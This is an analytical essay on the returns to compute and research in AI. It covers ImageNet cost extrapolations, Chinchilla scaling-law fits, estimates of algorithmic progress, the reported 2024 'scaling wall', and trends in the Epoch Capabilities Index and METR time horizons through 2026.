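The published interval for r doesn't account for either source of uncertainty. Using the same author count with Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months lowers r to below 1. Like other headcounts, the author count leaves out computers, so the true r is lower if computing power per researcher grew. It also gives a student who helped with one paper the same weight as someone who worked on vision all year.

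### The price of further accuracy

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much more computing power each reduction in error had taken. For ImageNet, they found that computing power rose with the ninth power of performance, defined as the inverse of the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore took 2^9, or 512, times as much computing power. The 95 per cent interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9.

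Thompson and colleagues argue that the exponent could in theory be as low as 4. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times the data. Training computation is proportional to the size of the network multiplied by the amount of data. If the network has to grow in proportion to the data, halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the computation.

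| Exponent | Basis | Extra computing power to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Best case in theory | 16-fold |
| 9 | ImageNet, operations for one pass through the network | 512-fold |
| about 14 | ImageNet, chips multiplied by speed and training time | about 16,000-fold |

They then extrapolated to lower error rates. The best top-1 error rate was 11.5 per cent, from a model that cost about $1 million to train. Reaching 5 per cent would take about 100,000 times as much computing power and cost about $100 billion. Reaching 1 per cent would cost $10^20, far more than the world economy produces in a year. An exponential curve fitted past results about equally well but put the cost of reaching 5 per cent at $10^19, a hundred million times higher. The data therefore gave much stronger support to the claim that further accuracy would be expensive than to any particular estimate of the cost.

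Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that progress with existing methods was becoming unaffordable and that researchers would need much more efficient ones. Accuracy continued to improve. In Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison, ViT-e had an error rate of about 9 per cent in 2022. With an exponent of 14, the step from 11.5 to 9 per cent should have taken roughly 30 times as much computing power, so this progress is compatible with steeply rising costs.

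Better algorithms could bring the 5 per cent target within the existing budget, but only slowly. Thompson and colleagues, allowing for a time trend, estimated that three years of algorithmic progress were worth a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, algorithms alone would supply the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years. It would take about 12 years at Erdil and Besiroglu's rate and about 22 at Hernandez and Brown's. Thompson and colleagues caution that this progress may help more in matching old results than in setting new records.

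The fitted curves also assume that the error rate can keep falling towards zero. If more than 5 per cent of the labels in the test are wrong or ambiguous, a system that classified every picture correctly would still miss the target of a 5 per cent error rate, however much its developers spent.

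## Language models and the cost of scale

Companies developing language models have mostly paid for further accuracy, although Thompson and colleagues expected the cost to drive researchers towards cheaper methods. A language model predicts how a text continues, and since GPT-2, developers have improved these models largely by training bigger ones on more text.

### Training compute and its price

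*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems built since 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 18 to 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Better chips supplied most of this growth, so the cost of training a leading system changed little. After 2010, compute doubled about every six months, far faster than chips improved.

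Estimates of how fast compute has grown depend on which systems are included. Earlier work found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 and more than two years for 2018 to 2020. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

Costs have grown more slowly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of a leading training run rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. It puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate, a leading model would have cost roughly $1 million in early 2019, when GPT-2 appeared, and would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. GPT-2 itself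 may have cost much less than $1 million. There appears to be no comparable published estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026.

These figures cover electricity and the value that the hardware loses during the final run. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, but OpenAI could reuse it. Experiments and failed attempts also add to the cost, and Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. For the four models they examined in detail, pay for research staff, including shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs.

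If training compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 2.4-fold, a dollar buys about twice as much compute as it did the year before. This estimate is rough because the two growth rates come from different sets of models. Still, as with Douglas and Verstyuk's model of the whole field, returns look better per dollar than per operation.

### The Chinchilla formula

Developers have measured the effect of extra compute on language models unusually precisely, because they can train many small models and calculate each one's loss. To do this, they split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and record the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2),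 or about 14 per cent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell smoothly as a power of model size, of data and of training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that combines size and data:

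L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The term A/N^α is the loss that arises because the model is finite.
- D is the number of tokens it trains on. The term B/D^β is the loss that arises because training is finite.
- E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes be surprised.
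- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 · N · D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that both should grow about equally, or roughly 3.2-fold each for the same increase.

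Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected Hoffmann and colleagues' constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the results. Their reported uncertainty ranges were also so narrow that justifying them would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

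### What ten times the compute buys

With 10^21 training operations, the corrected formula predicts the lowest loss for a model of 2.8 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. That loss is about 2.31, the sum of the irreducible 1.817, a size term of 0.250 and a data term of 0.238.

With ten times the compute, the best choice is 9 billion parameters and 184 billion tokens. Both terms shrink by the same proportion, and their sum falls from 0.488 to 0.324. In general, the reducible loss (the loss above E) is proportional to C^(−0.178), where C is training compute and 0.178 is αβ/(α + β). Since 10^(−0.178) is 0.66, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

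| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.306 | – | 10.0% |
| 10^22 | 2.141 | 0.164 | 11.8% |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 0.109 | 13.1% |
| 10^24 | 1.960 | 0.072 | 14.1% |
| 10^25 | 1.912 | 0.048 | 14.8% |
| 10^26 | 1.880 | 0.032 | 15.3% |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | – | 16.2% |

Returns in this table diminish because of the formula used to calculate it, and any formula with a floor and negative powers of the inputs would give similar results. Each step adds ten times as many operations as the one before but lowers the loss by only two-thirds as much, so an added operation reduces the loss by about a fifteenth as much as it did one step earlier. As with error rates, progress looks steadier in relative terms, because the reducible loss shrinks by the same proportion at each step.

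The size of that proportion is less certain than the table suggests. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute with the corrected constants and about 90 times with the original ones. The largest models in the experiments had 16 billion parameters and the longest training runs used 500 billion tokens, so no single run could exceed about 5 × 10^22 operations, and the table's lower rows are extrapolations. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, about half of the reducible loss predicted at 10^26 operations, so the formula gives only a very rough estimate of how much improvement remains possible at that scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical models because their slope can differ between settings.

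Developers also depart from the formula on purpose. A ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. They accept less improvement per training operation to save money every time someone uses the model.

### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

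Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would be only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's, or 0.05 lower with the original constants. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher's score.

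A small improvement in a model's average loss can include a large improvement on a few important tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation and the rest are easy connecting words. If the model's probability for the answer rises from 5 to 95 per cent and nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.03, but the model goes from nearly always failing at the calculation to nearly always succeeding.

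Small improvements in reliability can greatly improve performance on long tasks. A program that must get 100 steps right in a row succeeds 13 per cent of the time if it is 98 per cent reliable at each step, and 37 per cent of the time if it is 99 per cent reliable. Scaling laws for loss therefore cannot show whether the practical benefits of scale diminish. The gain may be large for tasks the model has just become able to do, and negligible for tasks it could already do or is still far from doing.

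CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made the pessimistic case in *Scaling AI* (2023) using a practical measure, the share of computer programs that a model writes correctly.

| Computing budget | Pass rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

CSET called these returns sharply diminishing. The first tenfold increase adds 10 points and the second only 5, while the last 10 points take a thousandfold increase. The decline is much milder when measured by the share of failures each increase removes. The first tenfold increase removes 29 per cent of failures, the second 20 per cent, and each of the three further tenfold increases to a trillion dollars about 21 per cent.

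When CSET published these projections, the record pass rates were already higher, because people had found better ways to use existing models. CSET took this as a sign that researchers' ingenuity could outperform large investments. The projections were a reasonable estimate of what more compute would achieve with the same methods, but a poor forecast of pass rates. CSET also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but the fivefold annual growth reported in 2026 does not support this.

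### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The contribution of better methods is harder to measure than that of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, puts the annual reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability at between threefold and sixtyfold. Over three years, those rates would compound to reductions of 27-fold and 216,000-fold.

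The low end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. It used a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each year acts like an increase in parameters and data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, usually rounded to three.

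They extrapolated this to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no two models in their data differed by as much as 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. They used Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu had for images, to attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction to greater scale and the rest to algorithms.

For a later estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of ability, combining scores from 38 benchmarks. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.) They related a model's score to its training compute as follows:

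score = k · ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much adding compute helps when the method stays the same, while b measures the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three generations of LLaMA, a series of models from Meta, because models within one generation share a training method. The annual rise in b among the best models then gives an equivalent saving in compute, exp(annual rise in b / k).

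| Models used to estimate k | k | Annual rise in b | Annual fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The average k gives about sixfold progress, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The range is wide because k affects the estimate in two ways. If compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement, and each point of improvement corresponds to a larger multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

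The high-end estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute needed to reach a level of ability that some model had already shown. The paper estimates that this amount fell 16- to 60-fold per year from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this figure includes post-training, the further training that a model gets after learning to predict text.

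Catching up may also be easier than leading. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation, so the small model's training compute leaves out most of the computing behind its abilities. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their 2025 analysis for this reason. The MIRI estimate also rests on few data points and excludes closed models whose training compute is unknown. According to one reply in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, this exclusion is a weakness, but it is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high.

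The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A company deciding how much to spend on the next record-breaking model needs the rate at the frontier, while a government worried about how soon others could copy an existing model needs the catch-up rate.

Some estimates agree, but their agreement is only weak confirmation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving time, which concerns text prediction, with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a study of prices that found threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The price study concerns the cost of running models, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the evidence on running costs comes from only two benchmarks and a small selection of open models.

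Better data may account for much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that it does. It notes that two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it probably from large AI developers. Ho and colleagues said in 2024 that their method cannot separate better data from better use of data. If part of the improvement came from data that developers bought, a calculation that counts only researchers or only compute as the input will overstate the return.

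### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. It lets a model relate each token directly to every earlier one. The leading design before it, the LSTM, reads a text in order and keeps a running memory.

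The researchers first ran ablation experiments, replacing one part of a small modern Transformer with an older version and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM because the benefits overlapped. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

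They then checked whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and two kinds of Transformer, a modern one and one with most of the later improvements removed, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted a power law relating reducible loss to compute.

| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | −0.093 |
| Transformer without most later improvements | −0.089 |
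| LSTM | −0.067 |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute increases, so the later improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly. Each time the Transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must increase about 24-fold (10 to the power of 0.093/0.067) to match the improvement, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

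The change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to the Chinchilla balance also matters more for larger models. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at these gains over the LSTM:

| Source | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
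| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two rows, 88 per cent of the total, depend on scale. The total is still below 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small improvements could account for the difference. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain might be about 20-fold. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold over ten years, so for small models algorithms may have improved more slowly than chips.

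This undermines the usual practice of treating algorithms and compute as separate inputs. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is only straightforward if efficiency stays the same when compute changes. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of Transformer every year with a growing budget. The model's efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not rise when measured against a plain Transformer. The first comparison would show rapid algorithmic progress even though the developer has invented nothing.

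Estimates of r, the returns to research, have the same weakness, because they credit researchers with gains that came from running an old idea on larger computers. Those gains would stop if spending on compute stopped growing, even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Ho and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that their total neglected this dependence on scale, and Cunningham and colleagues list algorithms' reliance on growing compute among the reasons to doubt that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration.

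The direction of this result is more certain than its size. All the final experiments ran on eight graphics processors in three days, and the largest Transformer used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by a factor of more than 60,000. Even with the measured loss at 10^16 operations held fixed, changing the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in either direction would put the total between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. An earlier version of the paper, which *Efficiency vs Capability* cites, gave 6,930-fold. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in nearly all the variations that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

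### The "scaling wall"

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the newest large models at leading laboratories were improving less than their developers had hoped, and many commentators concluded that scaling had reached its limits. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. It was the company's largest model so far, but it did worse on many tests than its earlier model o1.

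Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale shows what GPT-4.5 achieved.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1, at its high setting | 2.28 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so progress had not stopped. With the average k, ten times the compute adds 0.39 points. The 0.49-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 therefore corresponds to nearly a twentyfold increase in effective compute, or between 12-fold with the highest k and 59-fold with the lowest. OpenAI did not publish the training compute of either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.5 did better or worse than the trend predicted.

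The disappointment is still understandable. GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year on this scale. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so we should expect a modest gain from a very expensive model if the law still holds.

OpenAI had meanwhile found a cheaper way to improve its models. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out its reasoning before answering, which makes such models better at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The scale probably overstates their ability somewhat, because Ho and colleagues' benchmarks lean towards those subjects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which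 a model learns to predict text. But reasoning models need much more computing power each time they answer a question, and training compute does not include this.

Reinforcement learning was attractive partly because developers had spent so little on it. A laboratory that spent $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning would need another $900 million to increase the first budget tenfold, but only $9 million to do the same for the second. The increase in reinforcement learning could therefore be the better purchase even if it improved the model much less.

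GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to an analysis summarised in *AI software progress*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Every model that advanced the frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and progress over the following year was slightly faster than expected from the earlier trend.

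The evidence therefore supports only the claim that additional spending on pretraining had come to yield less than spending the same money on reinforcement learning, not that scaling had hit a wall. Epoch AI did not expect the saving in compute to last. It thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is cheap only while its budget is small.

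## Frontier models since 2024

The arrival of reasoning models coincided with faster progress on two widely used measures of what leading AI systems can do, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. This would mean better returns only if inputs had sped up less, and outputs are much better documented than inputs for these years.

### How the ECI works

A single benchmark is useful only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. The ECI, which grew out of the 2025 scale by Ho and colleagues, combines many benchmarks by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. In outline, it predicts a model's score on a benchmark as follows:

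score = S(a · (ability − difficulty))

S is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that Erdil and Besiroglu also used for ImageNet, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Suppose a benchmark's difficulty is 150 and its a is 0.2.

| Model's ability | Score on the benchmark | Gain from the row above |
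|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2% | – |
| 140 | 12% | 10 points |
| 150 | 50% | 38 points |
| 160 | 88% | 38 points |
| 170 | 98% | 10 points |

Ability rises by the same amount at each step, but the gains in score first grow and then shrink. Because successive models share some benchmarks, the method can place models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale also reflects how hard tasks are for language models rather than for people, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains. A different mix of tests can change which model leads. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score overall and in mathematics, at 170, but it scores 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's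 Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

### Faster progress from 2024

The table compares some of the leading models with trend lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
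| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

Scores change slightly between editions of the index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an earlier edition, and Epoch AI has also published a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares a single straight line with two lines joined at a bend, each fitted to the scores of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, when the rate of improvement increases from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The second rate is 1.85 times the first (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.1), which Epoch AI rounds to a 90 per cent acceleration.

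Reasoning models could have caused the acceleration, even though this bend comes five months before OpenAI released its first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini. The method required the two lines to meet, and a method that has to represent a sudden jump as a bend tends to put the bend too early. With separate lines for reasoning models and earlier ones, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points higher in September 2024 and then rises by 14 points a year, while the other rises by 6.

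Progress since then has been fast but steady. GPT-6 Astra, which was not used to fit the trend line, came within a point of its extrapolation. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that several curves that keep getting steeper fit the data almost as well, so the record does not rule out continuing acceleration.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. The same report found a speed-up in the ECI, in time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests, but not in a fourth measure, WeirdML. That test gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML is a weak counterexample because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

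The most recent reports add little. In November 2026, Zvi reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had caught up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, but he gave no score. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can complete. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the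 human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

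METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, and the table shows results for both sets. The new-task figures in the rows down to Claude Opus 4.5 predate a correction in March.

| Model | ECI | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes |
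| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | at least 16 hours |

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses the new tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the full period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are a sign of acceleration, but they are also based on fewer models.

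The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4. On the original tasks, its horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's, which implies a doubling every 187 days. On the new tasks, it was 61 times as long, which implies a doubling every 148 days. METR notes that most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide enough to hide a considerable difference in the trend.

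METR's March correction matters less. It fixed a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values, and lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If only the latest model's horizon fell, and by the full 20 per cent, an 89-day doubling time since 2024 would lengthen to about 93 days.

A more serious limitation is that the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the newest models reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks had an interval from under two hours to over twenty hours. Time horizons therefore cannot show whether the faster pace continued after the spring of 2026.

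### The same models on a line and on an exponential

The ECI has risen along a nearly straight line since late 2024, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. The two measures cover many of the same models, and the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose about 4 points for each doubling of the horizon on the new tasks. At that rate, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every 100 days, close to METR's estimate. Individual models can depart from this pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon, perhaps because Claude models are better at software engineering than other models with similar overall scores.

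Neither shape shows the return on investment. A hypothetical company might triple its research staff every year while its best model gains 15 ECI points and the model's time horizon, initially 30 minutes, doubles every four months.

| Year | Researchers | ECI points gained per researcher | Minutes of horizon gained per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.05 | 5.6 |
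| 3 | 900 | 0.017 | 14.9 |

For the same company, staff and models, output per researcher falls ninefold on one measure and rises sevenfold on the other. A ten-hour horizon might be worth ten times as much as a one-hour horizon, or much more if it lets a customer hand over a whole job, but neither measure shows which. Estimating a return requires a unit of progress that is meaningful in itself, such as the amount of compute that would have produced the same improvement.

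### Staff, chips and experiments

Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Nobody outside the companies has data over time on experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it grew about threefold a year, based on the growth in chips. This could be wrong, because companies can move chips between experiments and serving customers. Experiments clearly take up most research computing, however. The estimate for OpenAI is 90 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

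They combine these inputs by weighting each one's growth by its share of spending. If staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year while computing grows 3.3-fold, research effort grows about threefold a year. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency also grew about threefold a year, which puts r, the returns to research, at about 1. With a more recent estimate of tenfold efficiency growth, r would be 2.1. The periods also don't match, since the threefold efficiency estimate covers models up to 2023 and most of the staffing figures are for later years.

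These figures show no acceleration in inputs to match that in the ECI. Staff numbers grew an estimated two- to threefold a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2023 to 2025. But growth could have risen from doubling to tripling each year without leaving that range. On the logarithmic scale used for the ECI trend, that would be a 58 per cent acceleration, which is more than the lower end of the interval for the ECI's speed-up. The data suggest that outputs accelerated more than inputs in 2024, but they are too coarse to establish it.

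### Converting ECI points into compute

Cunningham and colleagues compared the ECI scores of many models with their training compute and found that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. At this rate, the 15 points gained in a typical year since 2024 correspond to an increase of 15/6.5, or about 2.3, logarithmic units. Since e^2.3 is about 10, this is equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in effective compute.

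The slope of 6.5 may be too high because, as with the straight-line fit for chess, a comparison across all models may credit compute with some of the gains from better methods. The Llama models that Ho and colleagues used to isolate the effect of compute provide a check, because models of the same generation were trained on about the same amount of text. In Epoch AI's table, the largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 15.2 points higher, a slope of 6.6. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 13.6 points higher, a slope of 3.5.

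| Annual gain in ECI | Growth in effective compute, slope 6.5 | Growth in effective compute, slope 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points (before April 2024) | 3.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 15 points (since then) | 10-fold | 73-fold |

As in Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress, a lower slope leaves more of the improvement to better methods.

The figure of 3.6 looks too low, since the training compute of the largest models alone was growing four- to fivefold a year. One reason for the low figure may be that the most capable models were not the largest. In the data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI puts training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later.

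GPT-5 was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about three times as many as GPT-4, and scored 24 points higher. With a slope of 6.5, that gain corresponds to a fortyfold increase in compute. Improvements other than training compute would then account for a factor of about 13, or nearly threefold a year. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, so this factor could be between 4 and 40. Even so, most of the improvement seems to have come from sources other than increased compute in final training. The comparison leaves out the additional staff and experiments that OpenAI needed.

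A model's score can be only loosely related to the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used nearly eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier and scored about 3 points lower. If xAI's methods had been as good as OpenAI's, the extra compute should have put Grok 4 about 13 points ahead.

### Paying for longer answers

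Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in a series of essays on AI and compute that developers have achieved much of the recent progress by spending more on each task. Training is a one-time expense, but a reasoning model's longer answers cost money every time it is used. If Ord is right, the acceleration of 2024 came partly from this spending on each task, which measures of training compute do not include.

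Epoch AI replies that the extra cost of reaching a given level of ability is temporary, because later models reach it more cheaply. Both can be right, since Ord's argument is about the cost of the newest abilities and Epoch AI's is about how that cost changes later. Someone who always uses the best model may pay more each year, while someone whose needs stay the same pays less.

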